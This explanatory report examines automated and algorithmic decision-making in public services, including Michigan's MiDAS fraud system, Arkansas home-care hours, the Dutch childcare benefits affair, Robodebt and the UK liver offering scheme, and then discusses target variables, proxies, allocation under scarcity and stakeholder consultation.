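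The new system, MiDAS, cost $47 million and began operating in October 2013. It looked for mismatches in claimants' records and sent questionnaires to those claimants. If they didn't reply in time, it could determine that they had committed fraud, according to a federal appeals court that later heard a lawsuit by claimants. But fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire is good evidence of that. The mismatch may be an employer's mistake, or the claimant may never have seen the questionnaire.

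Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and covered cases from as early as 2007. From late 2013 to mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93 per cent of those reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The review doesn't support applying this figure to all 53,633 cases, though people often do. The agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

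Claimants, local reporters and the state's Auditor General gradually exposed the errors. In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the findings. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that an audit in April 2016 found the agency still needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them. Claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

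The agency also had a financial reason not to check the fines closely. Fines for fraud went into a fund whose balance rose from 3.1 million dollars in 2011 to 155 million, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Wrongful and proper fines look the same in the accounts, so the early results could have looked like a success.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for attendants who help disabled people on low incomes with daily life at home. Nurses used to assess how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state began calculating the hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into categories by their assessment answers. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. People still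 carried out the assessments, but they could no longer adjust the hours if the result seemed wrong.

Seven people sued in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent and left them without enough care. That figure covers only the claimants, not everyone on the programme. Their lawyers also found that the software mishandled conditions including cerebral palsy and diabetes. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in the claimants' favour in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), almost two years after the formula came into use.

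In May 2018 a trial judge barred the state from using the formula because it had not given the public adequate notice. The state passed an emergency rule and kept using it. The judge held the state in contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The May ruling was about how the state had adopted the formula, not whether it measured need correctly, so accounts that say the courts struck down the algorithm overstate the result.

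The state could not simply return to the old system either. A federal official told it that nurses' discretion was not an acceptable way to allocate hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Winning in court gave the claimants some protection from the formula but didn't settle how many hours of care they should get.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

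Officials made the decisions that did most of the damage in the Dutch childcare allowance affair, though it is often listed as an automation failure. Parents can receive an allowance towards childcare costs, and must be able to show what they paid. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on earlier cases to give applications a risk score. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applications with the highest scores went to an official for checking. The model did not itself stop payments or demand money back.

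Officials decided whether to suspend the allowance and reclaim it. They also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, on suspicion of organised fraud. These investigations did not depend on the model scoring each family. Officials interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received 10,000 euros and couldn't prove that she had paid a 200-euro share of the costs might have to repay all of it. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

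The affair affected tens of thousands of families, and some fell deep into debt. Parents' lawyers, journalists and members of parliament worked out what had happened over several years. In 2020, the data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. A parliamentary inquiry reported that December, about six years after the best-known group of parents lost their allowances, and the government resigned the next month. By then, the government had promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognised as a victim.

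SyRI, another Dutch system, combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud in particular neighbourhoods. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes how ministry staff first screened out false alarms, and the agency that had requested the analysis then had to investigate every remaining flag before it could penalise anyone. A court in The Hague still halted SyRI in February 2020 because the law behind it was too opaque and did not protect privacy well enough, and human investigation did not resolve either problem.

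### One faulty rule and many fallible caseworkers

Caseworkers make mistakes too. The distribution of mistakes matters as well as the average error rate, because two agencies with the same rate can distribute their mistakes very differently.

Suppose an agency reviews the same 100,000 people every year for five years and gets 10 per cent of the decisions wrong. If caseworkers decide, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 41,000 people will get at least one wrong decision, but only about one person will get a wrong decision every year. If the agency instead uses a rule that fails for everyone with irregular work, and they make up 10 per cent of the group, the same 10,000 people will get a wrong decision every year. The total is 50,000 mistakes either way. A second review helps in the first case, because another caseworker would probably reach the right answer, but it doesn't help in the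 second if the reviewer runs the same calculation again.

Shared errors also make it harder to know what will happen when a system starts. Let *n* be the number of decisions, *p* the chance that each is wrong, and *ρ* the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The variance of the total number of errors is

*n* *p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*].

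With 100,000 decisions and a 10 per cent chance of error in each, the expected number of errors is 10,000 whatever the correlation *ρ* between them. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of errors typically is from 10,000, is about 95 when *ρ* is 0 and 30,000 when *ρ* is 1. When *ρ* is 1, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody gets a wrong decision and a 10 per cent chance that everybody does. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 3,000.

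Real caseworkers share manuals, training and sometimes prejudices, so their errors are not independent. The Dutch officials who applied the all-or-nothing reading made the same error without software. Software makes such errors more uniform and spreads them much faster. Information Age reports that Robodebt aimed to carry out as many checks in a week as staff had previously done in a year. At that rate, a fault could affect a great many people before the first appeal was over.

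In principle, shared errors are also easier to repair. Once an agency knows that averaging is wrong, it can search its records for every debt based on averaging, whereas it would have to reopen each file to find a tired caseworker's mistakes. But somebody has to connect a successful appeal to the rule behind it, and in Australia that did not happen after the tribunal's decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency set up a system to identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues, and that the new tribunal publish its important first-instance decisions on social security.

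### Was automation to blame?

Some researchers argue that the real fault in these cases lay with policy or law. Carney cites Paul Henman, who argued in 2025 that Robodebt was not a "techno-failure". The Australian Academy of the Humanities likewise attributes Robodebt's errors to human decisions. The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation partly supports this view. According to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017), it found that the automated system could calculate debts accurately and did not produce significantly more discrepancies than the earlier manual process.

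If clerks had applied Robodebt's averaging rule by hand, each debt would have been just as false and just as unlawful, so automation did not cause the error in any single case. If parliament had made averaging lawful, the woman in the example would still have received a bill for 2,600 dollars that she didn't owe, and she might have found it harder to get it cancelled. Carney points out that the courts stopped Robodebt on a point of law, and doubts that the safeguards of the time would have ended a similar scheme that was lawful but wrong about the facts.

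If the government had kept the data matching but had staff establish what people actually earned before raising a debt, many of the false debts would probably have been avoided. A discrepancy between two records is a reasonable cause for an inquiry, so the number of discrepancies is a poor measure of the number of false debts. Carney describes Robodebt as fully automating an existing process by withdrawing human investigation and oversight. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Bad policy made the debts wrong, but automation removed a chance to notice the errors and let the government issue false debts in huge numbers.

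Michigan offers a rough comparison between decisions made with and without people. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The error rate for fully automated findings was 93 per cent. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole gap. Still, nearly half of the reviewed findings involving staff were reversed, so the agency's process had problems beyond automation.

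The argument about policy is stronger for Arkansas, where federal officials wanted a formula, and a nurse using a fixed table of hours would have had to make similar cuts. It is strongest for the Netherlands, where the tax authority could have removed one source of discrimination by picking files at random, but the families it picked would still have faced the same officials and the same all-or-nothing rule.

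Full automation is no safer when the fault lies in the policy rather than the software. An agency can buy software that works exactly as specified and still do great harm, because the program will apply a bad rule to everyone, with no person there to question it.

### Newer systems

Australia is turning to an automated program to set the level of support that older people receive, and an article in The New Daily (2026) argues that a person must be able to override such decisions. The arrangement resembles the one in Arkansas, so it would be worth checking early whether assessors can correct a result that is plainly too low. The article is a warning and documents no errors.

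The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* (2026) describes a father and daughter in Texas who qualified for food stamps and other help in 2022 but were refused. It says the state's automated eligibility system wrongly denied thousands of people. This is also an opinion piece, and it gives no error rate. If the account is right, a caseworker reviewing refusals could have caught such mistakes.

A newer American programme, WISeR, formally includes that safeguard. On 1 January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, began using it to screen certain treatments in six states with the help of AI. The agency that runs Medicare says licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to refuse. But the contractors running WISeR receive a share of the savings from refusals, which gives them a reason to keep the clinicians' checks short. Private insurers' care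 denials have raised similar doubts about how much reviewers look at.

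## Choosing what the algorithm should predict

The choice of target variable largely determines who comes top of the list. The hypothetical city predicts emergency hospital admissions among applicants without a flat, so its score ranks people by how badly they would fare without one. Because the score doesn't estimate how they would fare if they were given a flat, the city can't use it to tell who would benefit most.

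### Need and benefit

Suppose two households are competing for one flat. Household A has a 60 per cent chance of returning to homelessness with no help and a 50 per cent chance with the flat. For household B, the chances are 40 per cent and 10 per cent. If the city ranks households by need, it picks A and prevents 0.10 returns to homelessness on average, whereas ranking by benefit would lead it to pick B and prevent 0.30.

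In symbols, let *p*₀(*x*) be the chance of harm without a place for someone with recorded facts *x*, and *p*₁(*x*) the chance with one. Need is *p*₀(*x*). Benefit, which statisticians call the treatment effect, is

*τ*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) − *p*₁(*x*).

The gap grows as the list gets longer. With 100 households like A, 100 like B and 100 flats, 100 households would return to homelessness if the city housed nobody, 90 if it housed all the As, and 70 if it housed all the Bs.

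An agency might also rank people by how well they do once they are housed. This is easy to confuse with ranking by how much they benefit from housing, but Household C shows how the two differ.

| Household | Chance of return without the flat | Chance of return with the flat | Returns averted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
| B | 40% | 10% | 0.30 |
| C | 15% | 5% | 0.10 |

C would be the most successful tenant, but the flat would make as little difference to C as to A. A housing provider whose funder counts only how many tenants stay housed still has a reason to prefer C. American homelessness services face a version of this conflict. They are supposed to put the people at greatest risk first under federal policy, but evaluators often judge programmes by how many clients become homeless again within two years.

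Ranking by need and ranking by benefit would give the same order if a flat halved everyone's risk, because the people at highest risk would gain the most. The rankings differ when the people at highest risk are also the hardest to help, perhaps because they need medical care that doesn't come with the flat. An agency that ranks by need is either assuming that this is uncommon or judging that the worst-off have the stronger claim even when a flat helps them less.

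That second view is reasonable, and the arithmetic doesn't disprove it. The arithmetic also depends on which outcome the city counts. Household A may well return to homelessness within two years, but until then it has a door that locks and somewhere to cook. If the city counted nights indoors instead of returns to homelessness, A might gain as much as B. Some of the disagreement over whether to prioritize need or benefit is therefore about which benefits to count.

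### What people choose when nobody sets the aim

Agencies often leave the aim unstated and let staff work it out. Researchers tested how people choose in that position, using the records of about 14,000 households that entered homelessness services in St Louis, Missouri, between 2007 and 2014. From these, they fitted a model to predict each household's chance of needing help again within two years if it was placed in an emergency shelter and if it was placed in transitional housing, which lasts longer and costs more. They then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, which of two households should get the only transitional place.

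In the final task, participants saw only the predictions, labelled low, medium or high. Of the 179 who had no instructions about the aim, 94 consistently chose the household with better prospects once housed, 67 consistently chose the one at greater risk in a shelter, and 18 did neither. With three labels, the researchers could not separate people who cared about the final outcome from those who cared about the change, so the 94 may include some who would have picked C over B.

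Seeing predictions also seems to have changed what people were aiming for. In earlier tasks, the researchers had randomly chosen which participants saw predictions. About two-thirds of the 126 who had seen them favoured the better outcome, compared with about a third of the 35 who never had. An agency could therefore change its policy without anyone deciding to, by adding a score to a screen.

Predictions also made people more consistent. When participants had only written descriptions of the households, the two camps chose almost alike, and each picked the household with the better outcome about four times in ten. When they also saw predictions, the outcome camp picked that household almost seven times in ten, and the risk camp did so fewer than three times in ten. If caseworkers behave this way, a score could make each of them more consistent while making an applicant's chances depend more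 on which caseworker handles the case.

The participants were mostly white men and none had been recruited as caseworkers, so the proportions may not carry over to a housing office. The two rules often conflict in the St Louis data. With exact probabilities and one place for every five households, they picked different households 63 per cent of the time. That fell to 6 per cent with only three labels, so coarse labels hide most of the disagreement. Caseworkers sometimes weigh benefit even when the score measures only risk.

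### Estimating what a place would change

Benefit is harder to estimate than need. Analysts can estimate need from the records of people who were refused a place. To estimate benefit, they also need records of how similar people fared with a place, and no household appears in both sets of records for the same period.

Comparing past applicants who got a flat with those who were refused can give a badly wrong estimate of how much a flat helps. Suppose some applicants have identical files, but half have a sister nearby who helps them, which nobody recorded. Those with a sister have a 20 per cent chance of returning to homelessness without a flat and 10 per cent with one. For the rest, the chances are 60 and 50 per cent. The flat lowers everyone's risk by 10 points. If past caseworkers gave flats only to people with a sister, the records show a 10 per cent return rate among the housed and 60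 per cent among the refused, so the flat appears to lower the risk by 50 points. If they gave flats only to people without a sister, the rates are 50 and 20 per cent, so the flat appears to raise the risk by 30 points.

A lottery avoids this problem, and a city with whole-number scores may already need one to break ties. When 80 people tie for the last 40 flats, drawing names creates two groups that differ only by chance. Suppose that a year later 16 of the 40 people who lost the draw have been in an emergency ward, compared with 8 of the 40 who won. The estimated benefit is 20 percentage points, but with so few people the plausible range is from about zero to 40 points. The city would need several years of draws to estimate the benefit precisely, and the estimate would apply only to people near the cutoff.

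To estimate how much a flat would help each person, a city that can't run lotteries has to assume that its records include everything that influenced both who got a flat and how they fared. It may reasonably decide to rank people by need instead, because it can estimate need more reliably. It should then say so, because otherwise people will assume that the top hundred names are the ones a flat would help most.

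### When the record stands in for the thing

A hospital admission is itself a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the harm the city cares about. A man who sleeps in his car at the edge of town and never calls an ambulance may be in serious danger, but the model will give him a low score because the records of people like him show few admissions. That score is accurate as a prediction of admission, since he probably won't be admitted.

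Suppose two patients are equally ill, and each needs 10,000 dollars of treatment a year. One lives near a clinic and gets all of it. The other can't take time off work and gets only 6,000 dollars' worth. If an insurer offers extra nursing to everyone with a predicted cost above 9,000 dollars, only the first patient qualifies. If the second patient kept getting the same share of the treatment she needed, she would have to be ill enough to need 15,000 dollars' worth before her costs reached the cutoff. Predicting cost more accurately wouldn't close this gap, because her costs really are lower.

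Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented the best-known real case in *Science* in 2019. American hospitals were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gives extra help to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and did not use race as an input. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so among people with the same score, the Black patients were sicker. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

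The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy on cost would not have revealed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by using a second measure, the number of chronic conditions, to compare people with the same score. Other agencies can run the same check. The city could ask outreach workers to assess a sample of applicants in person, then see whether people who often use hospitals are in as much danger as people with the same score who rarely do.

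The remedy was also fairly easy and didn't require a new kind of model. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 per cent. A target based on illness still measures need rather than benefit, though, and some very ill patients may gain little from a nurse's phone calls.

### Better predictions or more places

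An agency with spare money can make its score more accurate or buy more places. In the hypothetical city, 200 of the 1,000 applicants would end up in an emergency ward without a flat, and the 100 people with the highest scores include 55 of them. Suppose a hospital offers extra data for 150,000 dollars a year, and using it would raise that number to 60. The city would pay 30,000 dollars for each additional person it reached. It could instead rent ten more flats at 15,000 dollars each. If applicants just below the cutoff have a 40 per cent chance of admission, the city would reach four more people, at 37,500 dollars each.

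In general, let *C* be the yearly cost of the better model and *Δ* the number of additional people in need that it brings above the cutoff. Let *c* be the cost of one more place and *q* the chance that the next person in line is in need. The better model reaches people more cheaply if

*C* / *Δ* < *c* / *q*.

In this example, the data is slightly better value than the flats. If it had raised the 55 to only 58, it would have cost 50,000 dollars a person and the flats would have been better value. The comparison also slightly understates the benefit of flats, because they house six other people who would have stayed out of hospital anyway, whereas each person the better model moves above the cutoff pushes someone else below it.

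How much prediction can help depends on the number of flats. With 100 flats, a lottery would reach 20 of the 200 people in need on average and a perfect ranking would reach 100, so prediction could reach at most 80 more. This maximum gain is 8 with 10 flats and 160 with 200 flats. It then falls to 80 with 600 flats and to zero with 1,000, when everyone gets a flat.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) uses the case of long-term unemployment in Germany to compare what an agency gains from slightly more capacity with what it gains from slightly better prediction. The agency can then compare the ratio of those gains with the ratio of their prices. The paper assumes that the agency aims to help the people in greatest need. An agency that aims to help the people who would benefit most would also need to estimate what the help achieves.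 Wisconsin's warnings about pupils at risk of dropping out raise the same issue.

Sometimes an agency can do without individual scores. Suppose half the city's applicants live in a district where 35 per cent are in need and half in one where 5 per cent are. With 100 flats, a lottery confined to the poorer district would house 35 people in need, compared with 20 for a citywide lottery and 55 for the model. If both districts had a rate of 20 per cent, choosing by district would do no better than the citywide lottery. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt model the general case in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (2024) and find that individual predictions do better than averages for whole schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods only when those units are fairly equal and the budget is large. A district rule would still miss people in need who live in the richer district.

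### How a strict ranking spreads a shortage

The number of places also affects how much the choice of target matters. Moon and Guha show that, under a strict ranking, a budget cut falls on whichever group is at the cutoff. Suppose a score sorts 300 applicants into groups of 50, 100 and 150. With 80 places, their chances are 1, 0.3 and 0, because the first group takes 50 places and the middle group shares the other 30. If the city loses 30 places, the middle group's chance falls to 0 and the other groups' chances stay the same.

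With fixed shares, all three groups' chances would have fallen by the same proportion. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, they would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, from 0.24 to 0.15, and from about 0.11 to about 0.07.

A strict ranking can also widen the relative disparity between kinds of people when places run short, even if the score treats everyone in a group alike. Suppose 150 of the 300 applicants are migrants, with 30 in the first group, 50 in the middle and 70 in the last. The other 150 have 20, 50 and 80. With 80 places, 30 per cent of migrants and 23 per cent of the others get one. With 50 places, 20 per cent of migrants and 13 per cent of the others do. The gap is just under seven percentage points in both cases, but migrants are 1.3 times as likely as the others to get a place when there are 80, and 1.5 times as likely when there are 50.

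Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to look at the percentage-point gap between groups' chances, while people in the queue feel the ratio. They used shelter data from a large North American city. If the city had housing for 5 per cent of its shelter population and put families strictly ahead of single adults, 5.5 per cent of refugee claimants and 4.4 per cent of other people would be housed. The gap is about one percentage point, but the refugee claimants' chance is roughly a quarter higher, because they are more likely to be in families. Reserving 70 per cent of the housing for families and 30 per cent for single adults would halve the relative difference.

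The city may have good reasons to house families first, so these disparities aren't evidence of a mistake. But a target that moves a few people into the top group may determine almost entirely who gets a place when places are scarce, though it changes little when they are plentiful.

### The UK's liver offering scheme

The United Kingdom's scheme for allocating scarce donor livers is explicitly based on benefit. Before March 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. In 2013 the Liver Advisory Group of NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, set up a working unit to review this system. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the unit was told to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival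 from the day a patient joined the list. A year later, the unit recommended ranking patients by benefit.

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three ways to rank patients for a liver transplant. Ranking by need would put the sickest patients first, so fewer people would die waiting, but some recipients might not live long after the operation. Ranking by utility would favour the people likely to live longest with the new liver, who tend to be less ill. Ranking by benefit would favour people who are likely to die soon without a transplant and to do well with one. The charity says benefit is the hardest of the three to measure.

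The National Liver Offering Scheme uses two statistical models. One, called M1, predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list. The other, M2, predicts how long the same patient would survive after receiving the particular liver on offer. The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between them over five years. If *S*₁(*t*) is the predicted chance of being alive at time *t* without a transplant, and *S*₂(*t*) the chance with this liver, then

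score = ∫₀⁵ ʸᵉᵃʳˢ [*S*₂(*t*) − *S*₁(*t*)] d*t*.

This is the area between the two survival curves, or the number of extra days the patient can expect to live during the next five years. A patient expected to live 1,600 of those 1,826 days with the liver and 300 without it scores 1,300. Because M2 includes facts about the donor, the order of the list changes with every liver.

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared M1 alone, M2 alone and the combined score on patients whose records were not used to build the models. They simulated who would have received each liver under each option, then counted deaths on the list and years of life. The combined score performed best. The test was only as good as the two models, because a simulation must also estimate what would have happened to people who did not actually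 get a liver.

The score decides only part of the allocation. The scheme covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury, and super-urgent patients and some others come before anyone ranked by score. A random draw sends about one in ten of the livers that reach the ordinary adult list to a separate queue for patients with less common conditions, who are ranked mainly by how long they have waited. This works like a fixed share and protects people whose benefit the models can't estimate well.

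Surgeons can also veto the computer's choice. When the computer selects a patient for a liver, that patient's transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond. The surgeon weighs the risks of this liver against the risk of waiting for another. A centre that declines can't give the liver to a different patient of its choosing, because the offer is valid only for the person named.

Centres often decline the livers offered to their patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports a median of two named offers per patient, but 69 patients had 11 or more, and one had 34. A patient at the top of the list may be offered several unsuitable livers in a row.

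Doctors have much more freedom with livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Those livers go to the nearest centre, which may give them to any of its patients.

### Results on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplant did not get worse. People who joined the list also lived longer overall. Members of the scheme's advisory group took part in the study. National sharing of livers began on the same day as the score, so comparing the years before and after can't show how much of the improvement came from predicting benefit.

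The later figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults on the ordinary list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Since it began, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. Within two years of joining, the figure was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme and has been 9 to 14 per cent since. The review found no significant change in survival at 90 days or one year after transplant.

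A growing shortage of livers may explain much of the weaker record, since no ranking of patients could have made up for it. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation* (2025), centres transplanted 813 livers from brain-death donors in 2017/18 and only 561 in 2024/25. Transplants from circulatory-death donors rose from 200 to 313, which offset less than half of that fall. Meanwhile, the number of patients actively waiting rose from 359 in March 2018 to 662 in March 2025.

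More liver transplants are possible, at least in principle. NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, has recommended a technique known as NRP in draft guidance. *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* gives NICE's official estimate that wider use of NRP could add around 150 liver transplants a year. Britain had 901 in 2024/25, so this would be an increase of about a sixth, and no other patient would have to miss out on a liver to make it possible.

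### Age, cancer and quality of life

The most serious criticism of the score concerns age. Researchers modelled it for 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 days for patients aged 25 to 49, even though the two groups were equally ill by the three standard measures of liver disease.

The scheme's designers set out to combine need with utility, but nearly all the difference in score between these two age groups came from predicted need. Without a transplant, the older patients were predicted to survive 263 days and the younger 861. With one, predicted survival was almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger.

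The five-year limit produces much of this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new liver would give a woman of 30 another 30 years and a man of 65 another 12. The score counts at most five years for each of them, so her extra 18 years make no difference. Under a 20-year limit, she would probably come first. But with a longer limit, analysts would have to rely on data from people who had their operations decades ago, and older patients would wait longer. Someone had to choose the limit, and it affects the order of the list as much as many of the medical facts do.

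M1 may also be wrong about younger patients. Patients leave the waiting-list records when they get a transplant, so the records don't show how long they would have lived without one. If doctors tended to transplant the sickest young patients early, the remaining data would understate young patients' risk of dying without a transplant. The Edinburgh researchers warned that limited follow-up and similar biases might make the predicted benefits inaccurate. They estimated that many younger patients would need highly urgent disease before they were likely to be offered an organ, while some older patients could reach the same score without being ill enough to qualify for the list.

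However, death rates on the waiting list became equal across ages after the scheme began, and a scheme under which older patients died waiting more often than younger ones would also need defending. The Edinburgh study modelled scores rather than following offers, and part of its data was synthetic. Liver schemes in the United States and in the Eurotransplant countries of continental Europe don't prioritise by age.

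Patients with liver cancer are hard to score from blood tests, because a tumour can grow while the rest of the liver still works fairly well. The scheme has separate models for patients with and without cancer. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient charities asked for a review of how the score weights age, for independent experts to check the calculation, and for quality of life to count. Days alive are also a proxy, since a patient who spends three years exhausted and unable to work may lose a great deal without losing any days.

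### Monitoring and redesign

NHS Blood and Transplant has kept the scheme under review from the start, and Allen and colleagues write that its monitors investigate signs that any group is losing out. Published reviews show that this monitoring led to some changes. The organisation re-estimated the models in October 2022. In May 2023, after a discussion in the monitoring committee, it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer. It removed this factor by judgement, even though the factor was statistically significant. Monitoring also caught an untested software change that had gone live by mistake in September 2019 and altered the number of patients who appeared as named candidates. Staff removed the change eight days after it went live.

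*NLOS*, a September 2025 statement by the charity PSC Support, cites the draft report of a formal review of the scheme, which found that other adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. The charity thinks the score underrates these patients. It says the livers that centres allocate at their own discretion have been a "lifeline" for some of them, because doctors could use those livers to help patients who had waited too long under the national scheme.

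As the charity describes it, the draft scheme would use a needs-based score that also reflects quality of life, and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients with cancer or uncommon conditions would join the same system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses. Patients could appeal against their priority, and a public tool would let people calculate a score. After seven years, British officials would be moving away from benefit as the basis for allocation, partly because it proved so hard to predict and explain. They would still face the old objection to allocating by need, that some livers will go to people who don't live long after the transplant.

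PSC Support backs most of this but wants centres to keep their discretion until the new system has been shown to be fair. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December that the review committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead work to put its recommendations into practice. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still defined the aim as transplant benefit.

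## Consulting experts, frontline staff and the people affected

Before an agency builds anything, it can easily change the target variable or drop the project. It also knows least at that point, so it needs to consult people who know more. In Britain, patient charities were still arguing about what the liver score should measure years after it began ranking patients, when any change meant reworking a national scheme.

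### What each group knows

Developers know what the records contain, but they often don't know how each entry got there. In the hypothetical city, an outreach worker might know that one shelter never logs overnight stays, so its regulars appear to have slept at home. An applicant might explain that people leave the question about drug use blank because they fear losing their children. The city couldn't learn either fact from the data alone, and both would change how it interprets a score.

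Domain experts know how well a recorded quantity stands in for what matters. A health economist could have told the makers of the American care-management algorithm that cost was a poor measure of illness. Statisticians can explain what the records can show. For example, a model trained on past fraud investigations learns only about people someone chose to investigate. Lawyers can say whether the agency may legally use a method, but their advice helps only if it reaches whoever approves the project, and with Robodebt it did not.

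Frontline workers know what happens after an algorithm produces a score. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that serves about 900 families for their paper *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*. They attended 55 meetings, interviewed 20 people and studied four algorithms in daily use, which covered matters such as the stability of foster placements and the risk of sex trafficking. They concluded that a tool needs both caseworkers and managers to trust the outcome it aims for. They also criticised tools that count only a family's problems and leave out its strengths, such as a grandmother who could take the children for a month.

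Saxena and colleagues cite earlier research in which caseworkers complained that algorithms don't account for how scarce services are. A score that points to weekly therapy is little use in a county where no therapist has a vacancy, and the caseworker is usually the one who knows that. Their eight-month study of one agency can't show how common these problems are, but it probably revealed things a questionnaire would have missed.

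People with no technical training can also comment on the details of a model. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues asked county workers who ran a housing score, service providers' staff and unhoused people in the same region for their views on it. Participants helped to complete comic strips that each dealt with one design choice, such as what the system should predict, so they could respond to that choice without understanding the whole model. They criticised the system's objective, data and model design, as well as how staff used it. The study did not test whether a system built on their ideas would house people better.

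### Why officials can't guess what recipients think

A study by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics suggests that asking the general public, or asking an agency's staff to imagine how claimants feel, is no substitute for asking claimants. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes the study's three surveys, with more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Respondents chose between waiting longer, for example eight weeks, for a human administrator's decision and getting a faster decision from AI with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongful refusal.

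*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders*, a 2024 preprint, reports that benefit recipients were systematically less willing than non-recipients to accept AI, though the size of the gap varied across 20 versions of the trade-off. About a fifth of the American respondents were receiving benefits, and half of the British respondents received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes.

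An average can hide a gap between recipients and non-recipients. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 per cent of non-recipients and 40 per cent of recipients would accept the faster system. If recipients make up a fifth of the population, 64 per cent of the public would accept it, although most recipients, the people it would assess, would not.

The researchers also asked each group to estimate the other's answers. Recipients estimated non-recipients' views without systematic error, but non-recipients overestimated how willing recipients were to trust AI. In the British survey, a bonus for accurate estimates did not remove the error. A well-meaning official who has never claimed a benefit may therefore be a poor substitute for someone who has. Telling people they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly.

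These choices were about hypothetical delays and refusals, so they don't show what a claimant who has waited seven weeks for rent money would choose. A dislike of AI also doesn't show that AI would decide worse. But many British respondents preferred human caseworkers even when speed and accuracy were equal, so better test results would not address that preference.

### Whom to ask, when, and about what

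An agency should tell participants at the start what they can change. The choices open to them narrow as the work goes on.

| Stage | Whom to ask | What they may change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before anyone commissions a model | People affected, frontline workers, elected members | Whether to rank people at all, and what the service is for |
| Choosing the target variable | Domain experts, frontline workers, people affected | The event to predict, and the harms that the records miss |
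| Choosing the inputs | Frontline workers, people affected, lawyers | Each input, one at a time |
| Planning the tests | Statisticians, lawyers, people affected | The groups to compare, the measure of fairness, and the results that would end the project |
| After testing, before live use | Everyone who took part earlier | Whether to go ahead |

Agencies and researchers tend to ask people about the items in the middle of this table. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviews 80 papers that describe their approach as participatory AI and draws on interviews with 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people about particular settings of a system but did not let them make the key design decisions.

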